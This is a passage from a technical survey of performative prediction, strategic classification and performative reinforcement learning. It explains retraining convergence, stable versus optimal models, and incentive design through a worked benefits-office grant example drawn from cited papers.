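To see why, take two models a distance Δ apart. The data they produce are at most εΔ apart, so the slopes of the loss on the two data sets differ by at most βεΔ. Refitting moves each model to the point where its slope is zero. Because the slope changes by at least α per unit, the two refitted models are at most βεΔ/α apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most

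ρ = εβ/α.

If ρ is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, and a standard theorem on contractions guarantees a unique resting point. In the coin example, the predictions affect only the outcome. For changes in the outcome, α and β are both 2, so ρ = ε = 0.2.

Convergence can still be slow. The office needs three rounds to reduce the distance to the stable model a hundredfold when ρ is 0.2, 44 rounds when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. If applicants take two months to respond to each new model, 44 rounds last more than seven years. These figures assume that the office sees the whole distribution in each round. The original guarantee for finite samples requires exponentially more observations as the number of variables in the data grows.

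Without the three conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the office publishes a forecast of how full its waiting room will be, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. Everyone stays at home if the forecast is ½ or more, and everyone comes if it is lower. An office that fits each forecast to the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same numbers to show that a stable model may not exist when the reaction has a jump. In a second example, the reaction is smooth and can be arbitrarily weak, but the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, so refitting always goes to one end of the permitted range. The model then alternates between −1 and 1, although there is a stable model at 0.

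"Performative Prediction" also tests retraining on a semi-synthetic credit task, in which a logistic regression predicts who will default. The applicants' starting data came from a real credit-scoring data set, but their reaction to the model was simulated with a formula. Each applicant shifted each feature they could control, such as the number of open credit lines, by ε times the model's weight on that feature, and their chance of defaulting stayed the same. Under this formula, somebody who is certain to get a loan changes their file as much as somebody on the borderline. The simulation can therefore show how retraining behaves if people follow the formula, but it isn't evidence that they do.

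### Stable models that perform badly

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie at most 2Lε/α apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. When this bound is small, it suggests that a stable model is nearly as good as an optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that L can be so large that the bound is uninformative, and that retraining can converge to the worst model available.

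In their example, the data are a single number z = εθ, and the loss is (α/2)θ² − βθz. Take α = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. Since ρ is 0.75, the convergence theorem applies. The office starts at θ = 10, which produces z = 7.5 and a loss of −25 (lower is better). On these data, the best model is θ = 7.5, with a predicted loss of −28.1. But once the office deploys it, z falls to 5.6 and the actual loss is −14.1. The office again predicts an improvement from the next round, but the loss rises to −7.9. Retraining converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, higher than for any other model in the range. The office predicted a gain at every step because it evaluated each new model on data produced by the previous one.

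This happens in the example whenever ε lies between α/(2β) and α/β. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex when ε is below α/(2β), given a further condition on how the data shift as the model changes. An office could then find the optimal model by trying small variations and moving in whichever direction lowers the loss.

They also propose estimating the reaction first and then choosing the best model for it. In the coin example, two deployments would be enough. With θ = 0, the office finds that need after a job loss is 20 percentage points above one half, and with θ = 0.25 it is 25 points above. The predictions therefore add 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, to need for each unit of θ, and the formula for the optimal model gives θ = 0.33. This calculation requires knowing that the reaction is linear. If caseworkers gave up on any household with a predicted need above 80 per cent,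 neither deployment would reveal it, because their highest prediction was 75 per cent. The supposedly optimal model would predict 83 per cent after a job loss, so caseworkers would give up on those households.

Forecasts that are right on average can be useless for similar reasons. In Perdomo's example of the event whose probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast, the randomised forecaster stays very close to 0.5 and is right on average. But its squared error is about ¼, no better than that of someone who knows nothing about the event. A forecaster who always said 0 would have a squared error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1 per cent of the time. Perdomo proves that forecasts that are right on average across a rich enough list of groups are also stable, so in this example a stable forecaster has almost the highest performative risk possible.

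Always forecasting 1 would be just as accurate as always forecasting 0, since the event would then happen 99 per cent of the time. If the event is a household falling into debt, the two forecasts have very different consequences, even though they have the same squared error.

### Finding a stable model when reactions are strong

When ρ is above 1, retraining may fail to find a stable model even though one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete, even for a quadratic loss and a linear reaction. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is equally hard.

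The basic idea of the proof is to use half the squared distance between θ and z as the loss, and to let the public react to θ with z = g(θ). The best model for data z is θ = z, so a model is stable exactly when θ = g(θ). Finding a stable model therefore means finding a fixed point of g, which in the worst case can be as hard as any fixed-point problem.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that such reactions are possible with ρ only slightly above the threshold of 1. If T is a hard function, then g(θ) = 0.99θ + 0.01T(θ) has the same fixed points. If T stretches distances at most threefold, g stretches them by a factor of at most 1.02. But g moves each point only a hundredth as far as T does, so the office has to find the stable model a hundred times more precisely.

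The result concerns the worst case over all possible reactions, and the difficulty comes from having many parameters. With one continuous parameter and a reaction without jumps, an office could find a stable value by repeatedly halving the range, using the sign of g(θ) − θ to decide which half to keep. The office could also force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that makes the loss more strongly convex, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful stable models.

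Randomising avoids the problem, as it did for forecasts. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider an office that picks a model at random from a list each time it makes a prediction. They call the mixture stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that stable mixtures are easy to find, no matter how sensitive the data are to the model, and even if the reaction has jumps.

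The method is to run any no-regret algorithm and then choose at random among all the models it has deployed. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same recorded data, which is almost the definition of a stable mixture. The remaining difference is sampling noise, which averages out because each data point is a fair draw from the distribution that the current model produced. Regret in this sense doesn't account for the different data that the best single model would have produced if the office had deployed it, whereas policy regret does.

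In the waiting-room example, suppose the office forecasts the average of all past outcomes instead of using only the latest one. Starting from 0, its forecasts are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, ³⁄₇ and so on, approaching ½. The room is full about half the time, and no fixed forecast does better than ½ on that record. Here the mixture is also close to optimal, but Farina and Perdomo stress that this isn't true in general.

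Mixtures would be awkward for a grant office, which would have to explain why two identical households got different decisions. The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model the office has drawn, not to the list. If applicants learned the whole list, they could prepare for every model on it.

The method also needs many deployments. For a convex loss, the remaining instability shrinks like 1/√T after T deployments, so reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 deployments, ignoring constants. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the tolerance. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, again ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better when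 the tolerance is below 1/d.

Their algorithm deploys a model near the middle of the range and measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. It uses the slope to discard the alternatives that don't look better on those data, then repeats the process on what remains until almost nothing is left. By then, nearly every alternative has looked no better than some deployed model on that model's data. A linear program then finds weights for the deployed models so that, on their combined data, no alternative looks better by more than the tolerance.

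If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the earlier conditions, the office can average the parameters of the models in the mixture, using the same weights, to get a single stable model instead of randomising. The number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1, so this method avoids the 459 rounds that ordinary retraining needs when ρ is 0.99. Even so, 70 deployments at two months each would take the office almost twelve years.

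These theorems require a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which, for every mixture, some single model outperforms it by at least ¼. The losses used to train neural networks are usually not convex in the network's parameters, so the guarantees don't cover them. Stable mixtures can also perform as badly as stable models, since Perdomo's uninformative forecaster is a mixture. Finding an optimal model still requires strong assumptions about how people react.

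### Learning from a sample that reacts

Most of these results concern a model's performance on the population that produced its data. But an agency often trains a model on one group and uses it on another. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what the agency can conclude if the sample, the population or both react to the predictions.

One of their examples is a German job centre that predicts who will be unemployed for a long time and offers training to those at high risk. If the training works, it changes the outcome the model predicted. Suppose the job centre tests the model in Bavaria and then uses it throughout Germany. In the worst case, people in the Bavarian sample behave as the model predicted, which makes it look accurate, while people elsewhere do the opposite.

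Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error. The limits depend on the sample size and the response rate, which is the share of people in the sample whose behaviour or outcome changed because of the predictions. When the researchers applied one of these limits to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, it grew looser as more job seekers were assigned to training. An agency can therefore guarantee less about how the model will perform on the population when it changes people's outcomes more. The researchers also show that retraining on a sample that has already reacted can tighten the limits.

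The proofs allow for many kinds of reaction, as long as the reaction is continuous. But to apply the limits to a rollout, an agency needs the response rate in the population, which Rodemann and colleagues propose estimating from the sample. In the grant office's pilot, that estimate would have been close to zero, far below the response after the rollout.

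## Models of people who change their behaviour to get a better decision

The retraining theorems only limit how far the data can move. To predict how the data will move, an office needs a model of why people change their answers. Computer scientists mostly use strategic classification, a game between a decision-maker and the people it classifies (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015, *Strategic Classification*).

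The decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features, the facts on file about them. Each person then changes those features if the gain from acceptance exceeds the cost of the change. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a person changes their features only if some change that secures acceptance costs less than 2. The decision-maker knows the costs and wants to give people the decisions they deserved based on their original features.

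Economists call this order of moves a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a move, here a decision rule, and the follower sees it and responds. Using a formula for how people react instead of data from past deployments, the leader can work out the response to every possible rule in advance and publish the rule that does best after the response. In performative prediction, this rule is called performatively optimal.

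### A cut-off, a cost and a gain

As before, a cut-off of 50 would send 170 of the grant office's 1,300 grants (13 per cent) to ineligible households if nobody adjusted their forms. Another 100 households score in the 40s, and 60 of them are ineligible. A grant is worth 420 euros to a household. Raising its score by one point costs a household 40 euros, perhaps in fees to an adviser who knows which answers score higher, and doesn't change whether it is eligible.

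At 40 euros a point, a household will pay for up to 10 points, because an eleventh would bring the total cost to 440 euros. Every household scoring in the 40s therefore raises its score to 50, while those below 40 stay where they are. The office makes 1,400 grants, of which 230 (16.4 per cent) go to ineligible households, exceeding its cap of 15 per cent.

It can reverse this by publishing a cut-off of 60. A household that starts at 50 can still reach 60 for 400 euros, but one that starts at 49 can't do it for less than the grant is worth. The grants then go to the same 1,300 households that would have received them if nobody had adjusted. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for any rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold has to rise by the gain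 divided by the cost per point of the feature that raises the score most cheaply.

The correction is expensive for the applicants. The 300 households that score in the 50s, 210 of them eligible, would have got their grants for free under a cut-off of 50. If their scores are evenly spread, they now pay an average of 220 euros each, or 66,000 euros in total. The office still makes the same decisions it would have made if nobody had spent anything.

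*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this side of the problem by the social burden, the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they would choose to incur it. The grant example has 1,170 eligible households if none of them scores below 40.

| Published cut-off | Original score needed to get a grant | Grants | Ineligible share | Social burden per eligible household |
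|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 1,400 | 16.4% | €8 |
| 55 | 45 | 1,350 | 14.8% | €25 |
| 60 | 50 | 1,300 | 13.1% | €61 |

Milli and colleagues prove that when a decision-maker allows for people's responses and so becomes more accurate than the best non-strategic rule, the social burden always increases. The proof assumes that it is harder for people to reach features that indicate a higher chance of being qualified. Earlier research had concentrated on the two extremes, ignoring the response or cancelling it completely. Milli and colleagues recommend something in between for an aid organisation with limited funds. Here a cut-off of 55 meets the cap, with well under half the burden of a cut-off of 60.

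They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, because people need time to learn how a rule works. Their example is a group of romance authors who used private chats to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A decision-maker that sets the fully strategic threshold on the first day disadvantages honest people to guard against gaming that hasn't started yet.

The burden is also unequal if some people pay more per point. Suppose a second group of households has the same scores as the first but pays 80 euros a point, because its members have to hire a translator. Its burden is twice the first group's at every cut-off, so the gap grows from 8 to 61 euros as the cut-off rises from 50 to 60. These households can afford only five points, so at a cut-off of 60 those who start between 50 and 54 lose their grants. No single cut-off restores the original decisions for both groups.

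Groups can also differ in their starting scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They assumed, rather than measured, that raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone. Under that assumption, a higher lending threshold widens the gap in burden between creditworthy people in the two groups.

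### Rules with many features

Hardt and colleagues begin with school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can buy more and leave them unread. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. When each state has its own price and people pay the difference to move between states, the costs are a simple case of what the paper calls separable costs.

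Separable costs make the leader's problem easy. Under any rule, an applicant who has to move will choose the accepted state with the lowest cost. Whether the move is worthwhile depends only on that cost and the value of what the applicant starts with. So every rule ends up accepting the applicants whose starting value is above some threshold, and the school only has to find the right threshold. This also limits what a complicated rule can achieve, because it can't separate two applicants with the same starting value.

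With other cost functions, even finding a near-optimal rule can be computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of a spammer's cost of altering a message. It did better than a standard classifier even when the cost model was somewhat wrong and there was little gaming.

### Gaming and improvement

Studying for an entrance exam may make a child a better pupil, while having books that go unread doesn't help the child learn. A rule that prevents people from responding to it in any way would also prevent this useful studying. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can lead people to put their effort where the decision-maker wants it.

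In their example, a student divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. The teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, the student gains most by cheating. If both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies, even though studying isn't the fastest way to raise either mark alone.

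This stops working if cheating becomes too easy. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no such swap is possible, some weighted sum of the marks leads the student to study. So if every weighted sum fails, more complicated schemes that reward higher marks fail too.

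A benefits office can use the same idea against false forms. An applicant can understate her income on a form by changing one number, but if the office also checks payslips and bank statements, she has to fake those too. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume, however, that the evaluator knows how much each activity contributes to each mark.

Some changes in behaviour are neither gaming nor improvement. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that a child-welfare risk score that counts a family's past use of public services could lead families to avoid food stamps and public housing. Doing so would improve a family's score but leave the family worse off.

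### Why incentives require causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the distinction a formal definition. Let Y be the quality the decision-maker cares about. The improvement that a rule f brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise they say that it encourages gaming.

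In one example, a software company notices that skilled programmers contribute more to open-source projects and starts to favour applicants with many contributions. If contributing makes people more skilled, the applicants who respond to the rule become better programmers. If skilled people simply enjoy contributing, the rule produces more contributions but no more skill. The company's past data can be identical in both cases.

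Miller and colleagues turn this into a proof. Suppose a procedure could take any dataset, along with how hard each variable is to change, and either return a rule that encourages improvement or report that none exists. An analyst who knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes which, could use the procedure to find out. She names skill as the quality to improve and specifies that people can change only their contributions. If the procedure returns a rule, contributions cause skill. If it reports that none exists, skill causes contributions. By repeating this for every linked pair of variables, she could find the direction of every causal link.

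Observational data can't in general settle which variables cause which, so no procedure for designing good incentives can work from observation alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. A designer can still create good incentives by learning what causes what through experiments, but any designer who succeeds must have used causal knowledge, even if only as an assumption about which kinds of effort are useful.

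Miller and colleagues show that a decision rule can lead people to improve even if it uses features that don't cause the outcome. A test score doesn't cause skill, but if practising makes it easier to raise the score, applicants will practise and their skill will rise. Whether a rule improves people depends on how hard it is for them to make different changes, as well as on the causal links.

In a benefits office, "improvement" can also include behaviour that the office would probably not want to encourage. If Y is eligibility, a mother who turns down extra shifts to qualify has improved by this definition. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" and "improvement" usually carry a moral judgement from the point of view of whoever runs the system.

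*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues against sorting observable features into causal and non-causal ones. People often change a feature indirectly, through something the decision-maker can't see. An exam mark can rise because the student learned the material or because she obtained the answers, so the same change in the mark can be causal or non-causal.

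Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the sorting by making a strong assumption, that someone who changes their features becomes as likely to qualify as the people who had those features originally. The best threshold for a single score then lies between the one that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming, because some of the people who raise their scores now deserve to pass. The assumption is plausible for a training course that teaches the same skills to everyone who takes it. It is implausible in the school example, where it would mean that having more books at home makes a child a better pupil even if nobody reads them.

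### Who moves first

In all these models, people wait for a rule and then respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on how fast each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can write messages to get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, the spammers become the leaders. They then do better to choose messages that will still get through after the filter has responded than to write messages that beat today's filter.

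Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-hailing drivers who deliberately logged off together to raise fares. The pricing algorithm detected a shortage and increased fares, and the drivers then logged back on.

"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" proves that when the decision-maker updates much more slowly than the people it classifies, learning leads to the outcome that is best for a decision-maker who moves first. When it updates much faster, learning leads to the outcome that is best for people who move first. Both sides prefer the second outcome in one standard setting, where a logistic regression predicts fixed qualities from features that people can alter.

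This result treats the whole population as a single player. The drivers could lead because they coordinated, whereas one household that adjusts its form has almost no effect on next month's cut-off. The theorem also requires one side to adapt much faster than the other. A grant agent that changes its cut-off every month, with applicants who take two months to respond, doesn't meet that condition.

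People can also change their behaviour before a rule is published. Suppose a household that scores 48 hears in November that the January cut-off has a 60 per cent chance of being 50 and will otherwise be 60. Two more points cost 80 euros and bring an expected gain of 0.6 × 420, or 252 euros, so the household changes its form at once. If the office then chooses 60, the household has responded to a cut-off that was never adopted. The standard model leaves this out because it starts when the decision-maker publishes the rule.

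How much people change their behaviour also depends on what they expect to gain. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) let the institution choose the size of the reward or penalty along with the rule. If the grant were worth 210 euros instead of 420, households would raise their scores by at most five points, and a cut-off of 55 would restore the original decisions, but eligible families would receive half as much. Penn and Patty use different stakes for different groups to make the groups behave alike, and acknowledge that people who receive identical decisions may then face unequal consequences.

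### Relaxing the assumptions

The cut-off of 60 works only if the office knows what a grant is worth and what a point costs, and if applicants know the rule and respond exactly as the formula predicts. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, reviews work that drops one or more of these assumptions. She considers full knowledge of the rule far from realistic, but finds that researchers haven't settled on a standard model of partial knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) examines people who are unsure of both the rule and which features affect which, and bases its advice on designing rules for that case on numerical experiments. Experiments with people are needed to test how closely real applicants follow any such formula.

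People's best responses are hard to calculate exactly when the rule is complicated. For a weighted sum of features, there is often a simple formula for the easiest way to get accepted. For a neural network, there usually isn't, and a tiny change in the network can switch a person's best response from changing nothing to changing a lot. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) approximates the response by searching for the easiest change that would get the person accepted, then trains the network against it. This improved accuracy on common data sets, assuming people respond as modelled. The search is certain to find the best response only in well-behaved cases, so it can miss people who could game the network. If every change it finds is real, it gives a lower limit on the number of such people, but an office with a cap needs an upper limit.

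*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a decision-maker that learns as applicants arrive one at a time. The decision-maker draws a rule at random for each applicant and shows it to them. The applicant changes their features if this gets them accepted, and the decision-maker then finds out whether they were qualified. Regret compares the decision-maker with the best fixed rule, given how each applicant would have responded to that rule.

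Hutton and colleagues achieve a regret of order √(T log n) after T applicants, where n is the number of candidate rules. For 10,000 applicants and the grant office's 101 cut-offs, that is about 215 extra mistakes, ignoring constants, while the previous best bound gives about 1,900. The learner must be free to use rules outside the n candidates. It must also show applicants the rule it has drawn. If it hides the draw, applicants respond to the distribution the rule was drawn from, and the learner's regret can grow in proportion to T.

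A learner that sees only altered forms has trouble working out what applicants would have done under another rule. In the simpler case where some candidate rule makes no mistakes, Hutton and colleagues solve this by occasionally accepting everyone, so that nobody has a reason to alter their form and the learner sees honest ones. With the same numbers, about 2 per cent of applicants would get a grant whatever their form showed, and the office would have to count the ineligible ones against its cap. It would also have to audit the people it refuses, because the method needs to know whether each applicant was eligible.

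The guarantee still assumes that the office has a complete list of which forms can turn into which others. If it doesn't, Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, rather than to its logarithm. If the form has 30 yes-or-no questions and there is one candidate rule for each possible set of answers, there are over a billion rules.

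## Mathematical results on reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the policy

In strategic classification, a decision-maker judges each person once. A grant office decides about the same households month after month, and each decision affects who applies next and with what score. Performative reinforcement learning extends retraining to such sequences of decisions. Mandal and colleagues, who introduced it along with the environment map M(π), define stable and optimal policies much as in performative prediction. With J(π, M) again the value of policy π in MDP M, a policy π_S is performatively stable if

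J(π_S, M(π_S)) ≥ J(π′, M(π_S)) for every policy π′,

and a policy π_P is performatively optimal if

J(π_P, M(π_P)) ≥ J(π′, M(π′)) for every policy π′.

A stable policy and the best policy can differ even with a single state and two actions, a and b. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent that chooses a with probability θ receives a reward of ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Whenever the agent uses a, b gives a higher reward, so the only stable policy is to choose b every time, which earns ½ per step. An agent that chooses a a quarter of the time earns ½ + ε/8 on average, because its occasional use of a raises the reward for b. With ε = 0.2, that is 0.525 instead of 0.5.

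### Retraining on state-action frequencies

Suppose the grant office can check each form against either payslips or bank statements. The bank-statement check always catches 50 per cent of false forms. The payslip check's catch rate falls from 60 per cent if the office never uses it to 40 per cent if the office always uses it, because applicants learn to forge payslips. Using each check half the time is stable, since both then catch 50 per cent. But an office that starts by using only bank statements and retrains repeatedly will switch entirely to payslips, then entirely back, and so on forever.

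Like the earlier model that alternated between −1 and 1, the office overreacts because its objective is linear, and it would do so however weak the reaction was. Let n(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Mandal and colleagues choose these frequencies, instead of the policy itself, to maximise

Σ n(s,a) r(s,a),

subject to the condition that the agent enters each state as often as it acts there:

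Σ_a n(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} n(s′,a) P(s|s′,a).

The policy π(a|s) is then the number of visits to s in which the agent takes a, divided by the total number of visits to s. A linear objective always has a solution at a corner of the permitted region, where the agent uses a single action in every state it visits. A tiny change in rewards can move the solution to a different corner.

Averages of optimal frequencies are always optimal, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that stable frequencies exist, provided the rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the frequencies. This argument doesn't work for policies, because an optimal policy can do anything in a state it never visits, and averaging it with another optimal policy that does visit the state can produce a bad policy.

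To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty of (λ/2) Σ n(s,a)², which favours spreading time over many states and actions. Each round then has three steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and observe the rewards and transition probabilities that result.
2. Find the frequencies with the highest penalised reward in that environment.
3. Convert them into the next policy.

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.02, the office that starts with bank statements alone would use payslips for 75 per cent of forms in the next round, then for 37.5, 56.3 and 46.9 per cent, approaching 50. In this example, the share converges for any λ above 0.01.

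The general theorem requires far more. Let S be the number of states, and let ε_r and ε_p be the most that the rewards and transition probabilities can change per unit change in the frequencies. Retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

For the two checks, this threshold is about 3,400. For a problem with ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.001, it is about 190,000. The environment in that problem reacts weakly, since no transition probability would change by more than about 0.014 even if the agent moved all its time from one state-action pair to another. For the grant office's 102 states, a monthly γ of 0.99 and the same sensitivities, the threshold is about 6 × 10¹¹.

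With a penalty this large, the agent gains almost nothing by pursuing rewards. An agent that maximises the penalised objective earns at most Σ r(s,a)²/λ more than one that ignores rewards and spreads its time as evenly as it can. With ten states, two actions and rewards of at most 1, the difference is at most 20/190,000, or about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 10. Mandal and colleagues also bound how far their solution is from being stable without the penalty. The bound grows with S^{3/2}(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶, which is about 316,000 for the ten-state problem, ignoring constants.

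The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and simulated retraining can converge with much smaller penalties. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world, where a learner steers towards a goal and simulated partners can override its moves. A formula determined the partners' responses, as it did for the simulated credit applicants. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the partners' responses were close to all-or-nothing, but it could converge when their responses were smoother. Even in a ten-state problem, the theorem would cover λ = 1 only if ε_p were below about five billionths.

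When the office has only samples, its policy also limits what it can learn. An office that never pays households scoring below 60 collects no data on what would happen if it did. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the deployed policy visits every state and action that the best policy for the new environment would visit, and not too much less often.

### Larger, slower and noisier environments

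In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) replace the table of states with a list of features, such as income and household size, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their condition on λ depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. They also require any two policies that use states and actions differently to differ measurably in the features, since otherwise retraining could converge to the wrong one.

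A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, so the new theorem also applies to the ten-state problem with two actions. There it requires λ to be above about 0.09, whereas the earlier theorem required 190,000. If both theorems are right as stated, the earlier requirement was so large mostly because of the method of proof. But the new theorem also requires the transition sensitivity to be below about 0.0018 in this problem, however strong the regularisation. This limit is proportional to (1 − γ)², so it is about a hundred times lower at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9.

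People may also take several months to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by making each month's environment depend on the current policy and the previous month's environment. If a tenth of the remaining adjustment happens each month, the environment takes 44 months to complete 99 per cent of it. If the office retrains every month, it fits each policy to an environment that is still changing. It can instead keep each policy for several months before retraining. Rank and colleagues show that this allows weaker regularisation when the environment responds only weakly to the policy. They also propose a method that pools data from all the months a policy was in force, giving more weight to later months. This method converged faster in their simulations.

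Their assumptions imply that if the office keeps a policy in place long enough, the environment converges to the same state regardless of its history. This does not hold if applicants permanently learn which answers raise a score.

Some of the data may be false as well as out of date. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) allow an adversary to replace a fraction of the records with anything. Their method still approaches a stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of that fraction, so halving the error requires cutting the fraction to a quarter of its original value. They assume the agent takes every action in every state with at least some minimum frequency. To meet this assumption, a grant office would have to pay some applicants at every score and count any ineligible ones against its cap.

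All these methods look for stable policies. Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang, in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and Basu and colleagues, in another 2025 paper, look for the optimal policy instead. According to Mandal, both use variants of policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that increases its value. Their guarantees require regularity conditions, for example on the regulariser or the way the policy is parametrised.

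### Local and global stability

In performative prediction, randomising over models can remove the need for sensitivity assumptions. Mandal asks whether randomising over policies does the same in reinforcement learning. The agent draws a policy π from a mixture μ at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy.

The global stability gap of the mixture is the most that a single rival policy could gain over it, if the environments stayed as the mixture had made them:

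Gap_glob(μ) = max_{π′} E_{π∼μ}[J(π′, M(π)) − J(π, M(π))].

A gap of zero means that the mixture is globally stable, which is the same condition that stable mixtures satisfy in prediction.

By the performance difference lemma, this gain is the sum of the rival's advantages in each state, weighted by how often the rival would visit that state. Mandal's local gap uses the same advantages but weights them by how often the deployed policy visits the state:

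Gap_loc(μ) = (1/(1 − γ)) max_{π′} E_{π∼μ} Σ_s x_π(s) Σ_a [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q_π(s,a).

Here x_π and Q_π are the lemma's shares of time and action values for policy π in M(π). The local gap leaves out any benefit from reaching better states more often. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that, to a first approximation, no small change to the policy would raise its value in the current environment.

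Mandal's algorithm for local stability starts by choosing all actions with equal probability in every state. After each deployment it applies an update called Hedge:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η x_t(s) Q_t(s,a)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the agent spends 20 per cent of its time in a state where two equally likely actions have values of 6 and 5. With η = 1, the better action's odds rise by a factor of e^{0.2}, so its probability goes from 50 to 55 per cent. In a state that the agent hardly ever visits, the probabilities barely change.

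After T rounds, the algorithm outputs an equal mixture of all the policies it has deployed. With A actions, its local gap is at most

(1/(1 − γ)²) √(S ln A / (2T)).

This holds for every environment map, including maps with jumps. The proof uses the fact that Hedge's regret in a single state is small for any sequence of action values, even an adversarial one, so the regret is still small when the values depend on how the environment responds to the agent. Summing the regret over states, with the weights that the update already uses, gives the local gap.

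For a grant office with 102 states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and a total reward of at most 100, reducing the bound to 1 takes about 3.5 billion deployments. The sample-based version of the algorithm also has to start trials from states and actions it chooses. This is possible in a simulator, but an office can't assign a household a score of 48 and a matching history.

### A chain where global stability is impossible

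Mandal proves with an example called the survival chain that local stability doesn't imply global stability. The example can be pictured as a convoy that has to pass two junctions and can take the left or the right road at each. Bandits wait either on both left roads or on both right roads and stop any convoy they meet. They know the convoy's policy but not which way it will turn, and choose the side that gives it the worse chance of getting through. The convoy earns 1 per step forever if it gets through and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, getting through for certain would be worth 0.9²/(1 − 0.9), or 8.1.

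If the convoy turns left with probability y₁ at the first junction and y₂ at the second, it gets through with probability y₁y₂ when the bandits are on the right and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) when they are on the left. The smaller of these two probabilities is at most a quarter, and the convoy reaches that maximum by tossing a fair coin at each junction. So no policy can earn more than 2.025 once the convoy deploys it.

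Any mixture of policies can be compared with two fixed policies, one that always turns left and one that always turns right. Wherever the bandits are, one fixed policy earns 8.1 and the other earns nothing, so at least one of them must earn 4.05 or more on average over the environments that the mixture produces. The mixture itself earns at most 2.025, so its global gap is at least 2.025. Mandal's theorem gives a looser lower bound of about 0.51.

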